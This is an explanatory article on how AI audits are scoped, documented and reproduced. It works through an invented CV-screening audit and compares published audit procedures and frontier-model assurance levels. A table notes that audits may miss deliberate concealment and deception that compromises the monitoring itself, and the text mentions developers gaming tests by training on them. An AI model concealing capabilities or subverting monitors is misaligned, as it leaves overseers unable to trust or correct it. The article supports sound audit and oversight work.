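# How AI audits are carried out and documented so that others can reproduce them

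## What an AI audit is and what it means to reproduce one

In an AI audit, auditors examine an AI system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, compare what they find with requirements set beforehand, and report the result. Companies commission audits of their own products, some laws require them, and researchers and journalists sometimes audit a system without asking its owner. The people who rely on the report seldom see the evidence behind it, so it matters a great deal whether a second team could follow the first team's work, repeat it, and find out why the two results agree or differ.

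### The parts of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging from it how far something meets the audit criteria. This is the 2015 wording, as given in *Audit*, a glossary entry of the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA). The *auditor* examines the system or practices of an organisation, called the *auditee*. The *audit criteria* are the stated requirements, and ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) allow many kinds of requirement, including laws, published standards and the auditee's own policies. *Evidence* means records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criteria and can be verified, a definition that ERA's *Audit evidence* takes from the 2018 edition of the same guidelines. An engineer's remark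 that "we tested for that" is not evidence unless the auditors can verify it.

A *finding* is the auditors' conclusion on one criterion, together with the evidence for it. The *report* collects the findings for readers who did not take part in the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the report state the audit's scope, what the auditors left out, how much assurance the audit gives, the reasoning behind each conclusion, and the conditions under which it holds.

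The AI literature often omits some of these parts. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents, collected by early 2025, on audits that examine how a system's parts work together, not just a single model. Only 44.8% of the documents use the word "auditor", and those that do mostly omit the auditor's position or qualifications. Nearly two thirds propose a method without applying an existing one. The documents assess 33 different qualities, with an average of seven per document, and one document groups fairness, autonomy, transparency, reliability, safety and security under "trust". A second team would struggle to reproduce a finding about trust without knowing which of these six qualities the first team measured and how.

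### Audits and their neighbours

Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as measuring or characterising some property of a system or organisation, and verification as determining whether a particular claim is true. Assessment covers both. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment that gives assurance that a claim is accurate or that the auditee meets a standard.

A benchmark run, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions and receives a score, is an evaluation. An auditor can judge compliance from a score of 83% only if a criterion states what score is enough and for which version of the system. Red-teaming is a deliberate attack on a system to make it fail. Brundage and colleagues consider loosely structured red-teaming essential because it finds failures that orderly procedures miss, but a system may still have flaws that a red team did not find. An impact assessment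 is a study, done in advance, of whom a system may affect and how. Auditors can use the results of all three activities as evidence. They can also audit the activities themselves, for instance by checking whether a company acted on its impact assessment.

Audits differ in who carries them out. In an internal, or first-party, audit, an organisation examines itself or pays someone to do so for its own purposes. A customer or other interested party carries out a second-party audit, and an independent body such as a certifier or government agency carries out a third-party audit. Auditors are independent if they are not responsible for the activity being audited, so an employee can qualify. Outsiders still tend to be unconvinced by internal audits. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, attribute this partly to how much internal audits vary between organisations and partly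 to how rarely organisations share the results. This makes internal audits hard to reproduce, because the people with the easiest access to a system are often the least likely to publish how they tested it.

Now that AI systems do some of the auditing, independence also depends on the tools an auditor uses. Under the protocol in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a model that audits invoices drafted by its own model family gets grade 0 for independence. The protocol allows AI systems to produce evidence, but the audit opinion must come from a named human with the authority to withhold it.

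Finally, audits differ in what they examine. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) distinguishes technology-oriented audits, which examine a system's outputs for different inputs, from process-oriented audits, which examine the provider's governance and quality management. A technology-oriented audit could establish that a model refuses dangerous requests today, but it takes a process-oriented audit to learn whether anyone at the company checks again after changing the model. Brundage and colleagues later argue that audits of the developers of the most capable models should examine the whole organisation, because risk also arises from security practices, internal use and how the organisation makes decisions.

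### Where the practice comes from

Mökander traces AI auditing to three older practices. Financial auditing took its modern form after 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Safety auditing grew out of the dangerous workplaces of the Industrial Revolution, and its practitioners learned that most accidents in engineered systems come from flawed requirements or handling errors rather than failed components. Social scientists have used the word "audit" since the 1950s for a type of field experiment. In the best-known example, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that differed in the name at the top, and the résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. Financial and safety auditors depend on the auditee's cooperation and usually aim to reassure, while field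 experimenters often work without consent and hope to expose problems. AI auditors use both approaches, which is one reason the word "audit" covers such different things.

### Four ways to check an audit by going over it again

Computing borrowed its terms for redoing a piece of work from measurement science. *Artifact Review and Badging*, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), calls a measurement repeatable if the same team can obtain it on multiple trials, with stated precision, using the same procedure and measuring system under the same conditions. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a different team *reproduces* a result by obtaining it with the original procedure and system, which in computing means the original authors' code and data, and *replicates* it by obtaining it with materials the team developed entirely independently. ACM swapped these two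 definitions in 2020 to match the rest of science, so readers of older computing papers need to check which sense is meant. Results should agree within a tolerance suited to the experiment but need not be identical, and any difference should leave the main claims unchanged.

Traceability differs from the others because nobody runs anything again. Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, apply the word to the audited system, whose design decisions, data, models and training should be open to tracing through documentation and logs. In an audit it applies to the findings as well. For audits, then, the terms work out like this:

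| Property | Who does the work | Procedure | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Anyone with the auditors' record | Reading, no new test | Each finding leads back to its evidence, method and author |
| Repeatability | The same team | The same | Same result, within stated error |
| Reproducibility | A different team | The same | Same result, within stated error |
| Replication | A different team | One of its own | Same conclusion |

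### An invented case: the CV-screening tool

Suppose an employer uses a language model to score CVs from 0 to 100 and forwards every CV above 60 to a recruiter. Under one audit criterion, if two sets of CVs differ only in the names on them, the shares that the tool forwards may differ by at most 2 percentage points. The auditors take 4,000 CVs and make two copies of each, one with a name from list A and one with a name from list B. The tool forwards 1,640 of the A copies (41.0%) and 1,500 of the B copies (37.5%), a gap of 3.5 points.

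Some of that gap could be due to chance in the choice of CVs. In 240 pairs the tool forwarded only the A copy and in 100 pairs only the B copy, so the standard error of the gap is √(240 + 100 − 140²/4,000) / 4,000, or about 0.46 points. The 95% interval is roughly 2.6 to 4.4 points. The whole interval is above 2 points, so the auditors find that the tool fails the criterion.

For this finding to be *traceable*, a reader must be able to get from the sentence in the report to the 8,000 scores behind it, and from there to the text of every CV, the two name lists and the reason for choosing them, the model version and its settings, the script that computed the gap, and the person who made each decision. Financial auditors already follow a similar rule for their files. With the scores and the script, a colleague can also recompute the 3.5. This is *re-performance*, which means repeating an auditor's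 step from the record. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses the word "reproducibility" only for this kind of recomputation, from the same data and code. Recomputing the figure catches arithmetic errors but does not show whether the tool would score the same CVs the same way tomorrow.

To test *repeatability*, the auditors send the same 8,000 copies through the same version four more times and get gaps of 3.3, 3.6, 3.4 and 3.7 points. The spread is much narrower than the interval above because the CVs are the same each time and only the tool's answers vary. The auditors therefore state that a rerun should give a gap within half a point of 3.5.

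Testing *reproducibility* requires a second team with the same CVs, lists, script and settings, and access to the same version of the tool. If this team gets 3.6, it has reproduced the result. If it gets 1.9, the tool now passes, and the team can use the record to look for the cause, such as a changed model, a different setting, or a test harness (the software that sends the CVs and collects the scores) that cut off long CVs without warning.

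A third team attempts a *replication* without seeing the first team's files. It writes its own applications, submits them through the employer's public careers page and counts invitations to interview, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan did. It has no reason to expect 3.5, because recruiters as well as the tool now affect who is invited. It should still conclude that a name changes an applicant's chances. A disagreement would be harder to interpret than a failed reproduction, because the teams measured different things. Even if the third team had copied the first team's measure and changed only the CVs, chance alone could put the two gaps about 1.3 points apart.

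An audit can also include a criterion about the organisation, such as requiring the employer to retest the tool after every update. The evidence for this is test records and staff interviews. A second team can't rerun an interview as it would a script, but it can assess the same records and transcripts. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent watchdogs track inter-rater reliability, meaning how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

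### Why AI systems make this harder

An auditor checking a payroll program that pays time and a half after 40 hours can read the rule in the code, test it with 39, 40 and 41 hours, and expect the same answers next year unless someone edits the program. The CV tool has no such rule to read in its code, a few test inputs won't show how it handles the rest, and its answers may change even if no one edits it.

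Berghoff and colleagues named three of the reasons in 2022. The space of possible inputs is too large to test exhaustively, so every audit tests only a sample, and two teams that sample differently may both be right about different parts of the tool's behaviour. The behaviour also depends on the training data, where errors or deliberate manipulation can cause problems that reading the code would not reveal. And the inner structure of most such systems is hard for people to interpret, which makes a discrepancy between two teams hard to explain even when both have kept good records. Traceability and risk management were the most auditable aspects at the time, because auditors could adapt classical methods to them. Three years later, Verma and colleagues still listed opacity among the main obstacles. Another was that developers often treat documentation as optional and time-consuming, so records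 tracing a system back to its data may never have existed.

Language models make audits even harder to reproduce. Their output commonly involves some randomness, so the same CV may score 58 in the morning and 63 in the afternoon. Suppliers also change them often. In measurement science, repeatability assumes that the same or similar objects are measured over a short period, and a model that its supplier updates between two runs may no longer be the same object. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings lapse automatically once their assumptions fail. Sometimes a model becomes unavailable. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentine financial start-up that lost its access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. An auditor could not have rerun a test of Belo's service that day.

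Access is perhaps the hardest problem to solve, since better methods do not remove it. Most outside evaluators can only send queries and read the answers. Developers who grant more access usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues therefore set the standard that other auditors should be able to reproduce an audit's key steps if they have the unredacted report and the same access. A team without that access can attempt a replication, but it cannot reproduce the audit.

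### A reproducible audit can still be wrong

Results can agree with one another without being correct. JCGM (2012), the international committee that defines measurement terms, distinguishes *precision*, the closeness of repeated measurements to one another, from *trueness*, the closeness of their long-run average to a reference value. More repetition reduces random error but not systematic error. The National Academies illustrate the difference with three arrows clustered tightly on an archery target but far from the bull's-eye, and add that someone who does not know where the bull's-eye is cannot assume a tight cluster is accurate. AI auditors are nearly always in that position because there is no reference value for, say, how fair a CV tool is.

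Suppose the vendor repairs the tool, the name test now gives a gap of zero, and five teams reproduce that result exactly. The tool may still mark down every CV with a two-year break in employment, and so reject mothers at a higher rate than other applicants, which swapping names would never reveal. In Brundage and colleagues' terms, the test lacks *construct validity* as a test of discrimination because it measures something narrower than discrimination. It might also lack *ecological validity*, the match with real conditions of use, if the auditors typed clean text into the model while applicants upload scanned pages. Davis and colleagues point to a similar published case, a 2025 audit of melanoma-classification "systems" that, in their reading, measured only the models' performance.

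A weakness can also be real even when an attempt to reproduce it fails. For example, a red-teamer may find an attack that works once in fifty attempts, and a colleague may spend an afternoon trying to reproduce it without success.

Replication offers some protection against a badly chosen test, because a team that designs its own procedure is less likely to repeat the first team's mistake. In the CV case, a team that began from two years of hiring records might well notice the employment gaps. But two teams can also share the same mistaken assumption. Openness can even make a test less valid. The simplest way to make a test reproducible is to publish every item in it, but a developer can then train on those items, deliberately or by accident, until the score reflects only that training. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to commit not to view, keep or train on test material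 without the auditors' consent.

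## The stages of an audit, from scope to report

Before auditors run a single test, they have usually made most of the choices that a second team will need to know about. They have picked a system and a version of it, the criteria, the harms worth testing for, and the result that will count as a failure. Published procedures divide this work into three, five or seven steps. Split a little more finely, it comes to eight stages:

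| Stage | What goes in | Decision | Document | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product description; the law, standard or policy at issue | Which system, version and criteria; what to leave out | Scope statement | Auditors, with the auditee's agreement |
| Risk assessment | Scope; known failures of similar systems; interviews | Which harms to test first | Ranked list of risks | Auditors, with help from engineers |
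| Plan | Ranked risks; the access on offer | Tests, samples, thresholds, staff | Audit plan | Auditors |
| Collection of evidence | Plan; the auditee's records | Whether the records are complete and genuine | Records, and an index of them | Auditee writes the records, auditors the index |
| Testing | Plan; access to the system | Whether each test ran as planned | Test transcripts; list of changes to the plan | Auditors |
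| Findings | Evidence and test results | Whether the system meets each criterion | Draft findings | Auditors |
| Report | Draft findings; the auditee's reply | Overall conclusion; what to publish | Report | Lead auditor |
| Follow-up | Report | Repairs, deadlines, date or trigger of the next audit | Repair plan | Auditee, or both together |

In the invented case of the CV-screening tool, the auditors decide during scoping whether to audit the tool alone or the recruiter as well, which determines whether they compare scores or count invitations. During the risk assessment, someone should ask about breaks in employment, which the name test didn't cover. The auditors then set the sample size in the plan. With 4,000 CVs, the 95% interval for a gap of 3.5 points ran from 2.6 to 4.4, but with 400 it would run from about 0.7 to 6.3. Because that wider interval includes the 2-point limit, the auditors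 would spend their budget without finding out whether the tool passes.

Auditors normally send their draft findings to the auditee. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have set points in the audit when they can correct errors of fact or supply missing evidence. They also want the replies documented, so that readers can see what the company objected to and how the auditors responded.

### SMACTR, for audits before launch

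*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure for companies that audit their own products before release. The procedure, called SMACTR, has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Most of the team worked at Google, and they borrowed heavily from aviation, medical devices and finance, where auditors expect extensive documentation. They call the work "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", in contrast to how most companies develop AI.

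An "artifact" here is simply a document. Each stage has its own, and the procedure divides the writing between the audit team and the people who build the product:

| Stage | Auditors write | Engineers and product staff supply |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment | Product requirements; statement of the principles the product should meet |
| Mapping | Interview transcripts or a field report; review of the design history | Existing design records |
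| Artifact collection | Checklist of the documents that should exist | Model cards and datasheets |
| Testing | Results of adversarial tests; chart of ethical risks | Access to the system |
| Reflection | Summary report; mitigation plan (jointly) | Mitigation plan (jointly) |

The auditors have little direct contact with the system during scoping. In the mapping stage, they list who worked on it and what each person contributed, and they begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the foreseeable ways a product could fail and the consequences of each. They use this analysis to decide what to test later. The audit's documents can include a model card, which describes how a model was built, what it is for and how well it performs for different groups of people, and a datasheet, which similarly describes a dataset. At the end, the auditors gather all the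 documents into a design history file, so that a reader can reconstruct the main decisions, and condense that file into a summary report.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The failure analysis suggests that the booth will work badly for some autistic people and for people from cultures where it is not customary to smile in photographs. The datasheet shows that nearly 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. The auditors then test the model with inputs chosen to provoke the failures they have listed, and find that it performs worse for some under-represented groups. The repair plan might include retraining on more varied faces, asking customers for permission on screen, and leaving the smile trigger off by default. A second example, a tool that screens reports of child abuse, may be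 cancelled, because a false alarm can break up a family and a missed case can lead to a child's death. Because both clients are invented, the examples explain the paperwork well but cannot show how often the procedure catches real faults.

Two features of SMACTR matter to anyone repeating such an audit. First, if a document is missing, the auditors may require the product team to write it after the fact, or write it themselves. A model card reconstructed from memory is weaker evidence than one written at the time of training, so the file needs to give the date and author of each document. Second, Raji and colleagues do not raise the acceptable level of performance until they discuss the repair plan, after testing. They note that engineers will want to know how close to equal the error rates of two groups must be, and hope that the field will develop standards like those in safety engineering.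 Until it does, an internal team that sees its results first will be tempted to choose a threshold the product already meets, particularly since, as they acknowledge, internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit.

### A lifecycle map, and two pilots

In *Pragmatic auditing*, Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) objected that SMACTR serves only internal audits at one point in a product's life. They also doubted that an audit against a company's own principles could establish whether a system is ethical. They wanted a procedure that internal and external auditors could use at any point in the product's life. They started from the framework of ISACA, a professional association whose standards many auditors of ordinary information systems already follow, and kept its three phases of planning, fieldwork and reporting.

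Their main addition is a map of the system's lifecycle, which has four parts: formalisation (deciding what the system is for and how to measure success), data management, model management, and deployment. Each part is divided into steps, and for each step the map lists which documents should exist, who owns the step and who decides whether to go on to the next. The auditor and auditee use the map to agree which steps the audit will cover. The auditors then filter a database of questions, drawn from the European Commission's self-assessment list ALTAI, for those that belong to the chosen steps. In one pilot a spreadsheet was enough for this. They use the answers to decide which risks to pursue. The planning phase ends with an *audit program* that guides the fieldwork.

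During fieldwork, auditors can rely on what the developers disclose, trusting that it is correct, or use access to the system to check it and run experiments. They do *compliance testing* to find differences between the system and its specification, and *custom testing* to cover things the developers did not test or tested in a different way. In the reporting phase, the auditors compile the results and say what should trigger the next audit, such as a fixed date, a move into a new social setting or a build-up of complaints. They are also supposed to make sure that the auditee has acted on the recommendations before the next round.

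The first pilot concerned a system that recommends settings for a safety-relevant electrical actuator that moves a heavy object. Engineers used to work out these settings by hand. The system gives them a ranked list, and they choose from it and enter the settings themselves. The auditors worked with the product owner, the lead machine-learning developer and the lead interface designer. The product was close to market, and some of the data and models from its development were no longer accessible. The audit covered formalisation, model management and operation. It left out data management on the grounds that the data pipeline was older infrastructure that had already been substantially scrutinised.

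The auditors made no recommendation on privacy, but they found that the interface did not clearly show engineers how uncertain the recommendations were, and that nobody logged which setting the engineer chose. They proposed logging the choices and doing a dry run with the list shuffled. If engineers still took the top item when a better one was further down, they would be relying too much on the ranking. The auditors also asked for written thresholds of acceptable performance, which the product still lacked although it was nearly finished.

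The second pilot had the opposite problem, in that the project's data and models were not yet available to audit. GARMI is a research robot that assists elderly people, and the auditors examined its vision module, which tracks a patient's skeleton and face during rehabilitation exercises. If the module classifies an expression as pain, the robot stops. The project had already undergone a substantial ethical analysis, but without data and models the auditors could mostly just list what the team should document from then on and ask it to demonstrate compliance with data protection law. They concluded that auditors should check whether a system is auditable before they plan the audit, and that starting early saves effort, since root causes become harder to trace as development goes on.

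Both pilots used a simple measure of *audit coverage*. The auditors coloured the steps they had examined blue on the lifecycle map, with more blue meaning a more complete audit. They compare this to test coverage in software, the share of a program's code that its tests actually run. Like test coverage, the measure does not show how thoroughly each part was examined, so a blue step may have received an hour's reading or a month's testing. The colours for the remaining steps are also defined inconsistently. According to the main text, yellow marks steps that the auditors considered irrelevant and white marks steps they could not audit because material was missing. The captions under the two maps, however, describe the yellow steps as "expected but missing". Someone repeating the audit would skip an irrelevant step but ask the auditee again for a missing document. Adding a line of text to explain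 why each remaining step is not blue would resolve this with little effort.

### The criterion audit

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes the *criterion audit*, which compares a system with a published list of criteria derived from a law or standard. The paper models this audit on the financial audit, in which a company prepares its accounts and an outsider gives an opinion on them, so the auditors may never test the system themselves. Lam and colleagues work for BABL AI, which has sold such audits since 2022, so they know the practice at first hand and have a commercial interest in it.

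The procedure has five steps. The auditor first learns about the system from a questionnaire or interviews. The auditee then submits documents meant to show that the system meets each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion, asking for more where the documents fall short. Next, the auditor checks whether the evidence is true, for example by reading official communication logs or watching the auditee's staff redo a calculation during an interview. The opinion becomes final only after this check. Once the auditee has had a chance to point out factual errors, the auditor publishes a report that gives the result on each criterion and the overall outcome. Finally, the system receives a certificate stating whether it passed or failed.

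Lam and colleagues developed 14 criteria for audits under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Eight concern the statistical analysis. One of these requires the auditee to define what counts as a positive outcome for a candidate, and a sub-criterion requires a justification for that definition, since counting invitations to interview may give a different result from counting job offers. Three criteria concern governance, and one of their sub-criteria requires the person responsible for bias to have real influence over changes to the product. The last three concern the company's own risk assessment. The law requires only the statistics, and it does not require the tool to pass. Lam and colleagues added the other six criteria because they think the statistics mean little without them, but a competing auditor could use only the eight statistical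 criteria, or a different eight, under the same law.

They prefer checking the auditee's tests to running their own, partly because it takes less time when a company has dozens or hundreds of algorithms, and partly because auditors who run the tests are judging their own work. They concede that direct testing is the better safeguard against rubber-stamping. When auditors check the company's tests, a second auditor with the same documents and public criteria can reproduce the whole audit fairly easily. But if the company built its test on an unrepresentative set of applicants, both auditors will be examining the same flawed analysis, and their agreement won't be evidence that the test was sound.

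The three procedures suit different purposes. SMACTR starts from a company's own principles and leads to a decision about launch. Benbouzid and colleagues start from the system's lifecycle and expect to repeat the audit. The criterion audit starts from a legal text and ends in a verdict. It is the strictest about fixing its criteria in advance, while SMACTR examines how the product was made in the most detail. Only Benbouzid and colleagues published pilots on real systems along with their procedure, and those pilots consisted mostly of inspecting documentation, roles and ownership.

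### Procedures for the most capable models

All three were designed for a product with a particular use. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its developer may be running several unreleased versions. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues still found in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (January 2026) that few resources for evaluating AI both covered the whole process and could be used in practice.

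According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI companies, developers' internal teams typically assess a model's dangerous capabilities first and then the safeguards against them, and outsiders can support either stage. Outsiders who do so work within a process that the company designed.

Brundage and colleagues propose a more independent kind of audit, in which auditors choose their own methods and examine the company as a whole. The standard workflow runs through scoping, access, evidence gathering, analysis, verification, monitoring and reporting. They discuss scoping mistakes at length. Auditors may examine the flagship product but miss a riskier internal version. They may test a configuration that differs from the one customers use, since a new tool, a relaxed filter or a changed instruction can alter behaviour even when the underlying model stays the same.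 Or they may certify the public interface of a company whose model weights are easy to steal.

The proposal grades audits into four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), according to how much the auditors have to take on trust. The costs are loose estimates:

| Level | Time and cost | Typical access | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions; some internal documents | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
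| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to internals; sample logs; staff across several departments | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models; continuous monitoring; any process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections | Wholly new methods of evasion |

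At AAL-1, the auditors might conclude that they found no sign, in three weeks of queries, that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, they also reproduce part of the company's own work by rerunning a sample of its evaluations to see whether it carried them out as described. They also check statistically that the model they are testing is the one customers get. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they regarded AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible. They call the levels preliminary sketches, but a second team can still use them to estimate how much time, money and access it would need.

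The paper appeared alongside the launch of AVERI, a nonprofit institute founded by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief (Fortune, 2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the institute as closer to a think tank that also plans some pilot audits. It does not intend to become a large audit firm.

More practical instructions came in July 2026 from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes in ten jurisdictions, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the steps for outside evaluators in order: setting an objective, choosing existing tests, designing the protocol, getting the model to perform at the relevant level, writing the code, running it and debugging it. The UK's member institute, AISI, expects shared practice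 of this kind to make evaluations more comparable. The guidance covers planning and testing in detail but leaves out red-teaming, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results.

Legislators are regulating AI audits before there is an agreed procedure for them. Illinois now requires annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 article by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group. California will keep a register of AI auditors and bar anyone not on it from offering audits, while working groups draw up standards for those auditors.

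### What to fix before testing

If the auditors of the CV tool had set no threshold, they could have decided whether it passed by choosing between two defensible standards after seeing the figures. Their result of 41.0% against 37.5% is a gap of 3.5 points, which fails the 2-point limit. It is also a ratio of 0.91. US regulators have long used a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, and the tool passes by that rule.

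A similar problem arises when auditors don't decide in advance what to compare. If they make 20 independent comparisons on an unbiased tool, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the report mentions only the comparison that raised the alarm, the result will look like a discovery. Another team will probably fail to reproduce it, and nobody will understand why without a record of the other 19 comparisons.

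Researchers in other fields deal with this through *pre-registration*, which means filing the questions, measures and conditions for success before any results exist. Brundage and colleagues recommend it for audits. The International Network likewise wants evaluators to define what they are measuring, and why, before they build or run anything. In an audit, the plan should settle five things:

- **Criteria.** Each needs wording precise enough that two auditors with the same evidence would probably agree. "The tool treats applicants fairly" is too vague, and a limit on the gap between two named groups is about right.
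- **Boundaries.** These include the version, its settings, the filters and tools around it, and whatever the audit leaves out, with the reason.
- **Access.** The plan lists what the auditee will provide and by when. It should also state what happens if the auditee refuses. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion from an unjustified refusal, as financial auditors may.
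- **Thresholds.** The plan gives the result that counts as failure, and the treatment of results too close to call.
- **Rules for changes.** Someone has to have the authority to alter the plan, and everyone has to know how to record it.

Audit plans change during the work, and a rule against all changes would only encourage people to hide them. The International Network asks evaluators who refine a protocol as they go to document what they changed in each round, why, and how the change affected the results. It also helps to record whether they had seen any results when they made the change, because a change made before seeing results cannot have been an attempt to improve them.

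Suppose the CV auditors find that at least one copy has no score in 80 of the 4,000 pairs. The plan counts an unscored CV as not forwarded. The auditors now think this rule confuses bias with a technical fault, so they decide to drop those pairs, which removes 20 forwarded A copies and 10 forwarded B copies. The shares become 1,620 and 1,490 out of 3,920, and the gap falls from 3.5 to 3.3 points. They record the date, the reason, who approved the change, that the scores were already in, and both gaps. The change is harmless because the tool fails either way. If the gap had fallen from 2.1 to 1.9 points, the change would have turned a fail into a pass, and a reader would want to look closely at those 80 pairs.

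When a test is meant to measure the most a model can do, evaluators have to try different wordings of a question, because one that the model handles poorly gives too low a score. For such tests, the International Network says that prompts and settings may vary between models, but scoring rules must stay the same. So that others can repeat the test, the record has to include the number of wordings tried as well as the final one, since the best score from 50 attempts is not comparable with a score from the first.

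### Fixed tests and unforeseen faults

Auditors who settle everything in advance find only what they planned to look for. Benbouzid and colleagues make this point about compliance testing, which compares a system with its developers' specification and so cannot expose what the developers never considered. They cite COMPAS, a US tool for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, as a case where meeting the specification may not have been enough because of a bad choice of performance measure. They propose custom tests as a remedy but admit that these make audits "incomparable to a certain degree".

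If every auditor designs different tests, audits can't be compared, and a company can look for an auditor whose tests it will pass. Lam and colleagues report that little prevents this in AI auditing, and that an audit firm with strict independence rules puts itself at a commercial disadvantage. They also describe the opposite failure, in which a law's requirements are so restrictive that auditors merely tick boxes. Companies could also work backwards from published criteria to game the audit, although Lam and colleagues do not expect this to be an immediate problem.

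One common approach is to standardise the process and let auditors choose the tests. NIST, the US standards institute, does this in its outline for a standard on AI testing, which deliberately avoids prescribing methods because they are changing so fast. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* go through a company's controls one by one, but still tell auditors to use professional judgment and adapt the procedures. Brundage and colleagues want lasting goals with practices that can change. This approach keeps standards from going out of date, but it limits how comparable audits are, because two auditors could both follow NIST's outline and measure entirely different things.

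Another option, which Benbouzid and colleagues take from earlier work, is for the developers to write a structured argument for why their system is good enough, including their assumptions and evidence. The auditors then look for flaws in the argument. Every auditee produces the same kind of document, and the auditors can still challenge whichever assumption looks weakest. However, this method depends on developers stating their assumptions, and they tend not to notice the most dangerous ones.

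The most convincing reply is to do both kinds of testing and keep them separate. One part of the audit uses tests that are fixed beforehand and identical for every auditee, and only their results are used in comparisons. In the remaining time, the auditors look for problems however they like. If they find one, they write a new test for it, set a threshold, and run the test on data they have not yet used, so that the finding does not depend on the chance observation that prompted it. For example, auditors of the CV tool might notice that three applicants with career breaks scored oddly low, then draw 1,000 new CVs and compare versions with and without a two-year gap. The new test's results cannot be compared with anything in its first year, but if the test proves useful, it can join the fixed part in the next round.

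This arrangement takes more time, which is difficult in an AAL-1 audit that lasts three weeks. It also doesn't make the search itself reproducible, because a second team can repeat the test of career breaks but not the hunch that led to it. The fixed part will need replacing fairly often. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported in September 2026 that the systems were evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, and the International Network warns evaluators against using tests on which all the leading models already score too high to tell apart. Each replacement breaks the comparison with earlier years unless the auditors run the old and new tests side by side for one round, much as statistical offices do when they revise a price index.

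## How the work is divided among specialist teams

An audit plan also has to assign the work. A statistician can measure how the CV tool treats two groups of applicants but may not know which differences the law forbids. An employment lawyer is unlikely to notice that the test harness cut off long CVs. Someone also has to combine what the specialists write into one set of conclusions, and two teams with the same evidence can produce different reports because they combined it differently.

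### Z-Inspection

Z-Inspection, published by its developers in 2021, is one of the most fully documented ways of dividing an audit among disciplines. It began when a group of computer scientists tried to assess a real system against the European Commission's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI. They could judge the system's technical properties, but they knew too little about the field it was meant for and struggled to identify the ethical dilemmas, so they recruited people with the missing expertise. The experts are unpaid and take no money from the organisations whose systems they assess. After five assessments, four of them in healthcare, Vetter, Amann and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice*, described what they had changed.

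The audit uses the guidelines' seven requirements as its criteria: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. These are much vaguer than the CV audit's 2-point limit.

The process has three phases, and someone keeps a log throughout. During *set-up*, the team finds out who asked for the assessment, what will happen to the results and whether anyone important is missing. It checks for conflicts of interest, recruits experts, and decides which parts of the system and its surroundings to examine. In the *assess* phase, the experts hold workshops to work out how people use the system, write down the problems they see, ask for evidence behind the owners' claims, and sort the problems under the seven requirements. They may repeat these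 steps several times. In the *resolve* phase, they recommend changes and, where necessary, a way to monitor the system afterwards.

The recommendations are not binding. Vetter and colleagues compare the process to scientific peer review and leave checks of legal compliance to others. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) suggests using the process to prepare for the more administrative steps of complying with the EU's AI Act.

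### Who is on the team

Vetter and colleagues name eight roles and give an example of an efficient team of 15. The example also includes two *use-case owners*, people from the organisation that develops or deploys the system (in audit terms, the auditee):

| Role | Task | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Team lead | Coordinates the work and the reports | 1 |
| Rapporteur | Takes minutes, manages meetings with the owners, organises the material | 1 |
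| Domain experts | Check that the system addresses a well-specified problem in their field | 3 |
| Technical experts | Assess the data, the model and how the developers evaluated it | 3 |
| Legal experts | Warn of liability, privacy and discrimination problems | 2 |
| Ethicists | Help the others recognise dilemmas and suggest ways out | 2 |
| Representatives of end users | Speak for the people who operate the system | 1 |
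| Representatives of affected people | Speak for those the system is used on, such as patients | 0 |
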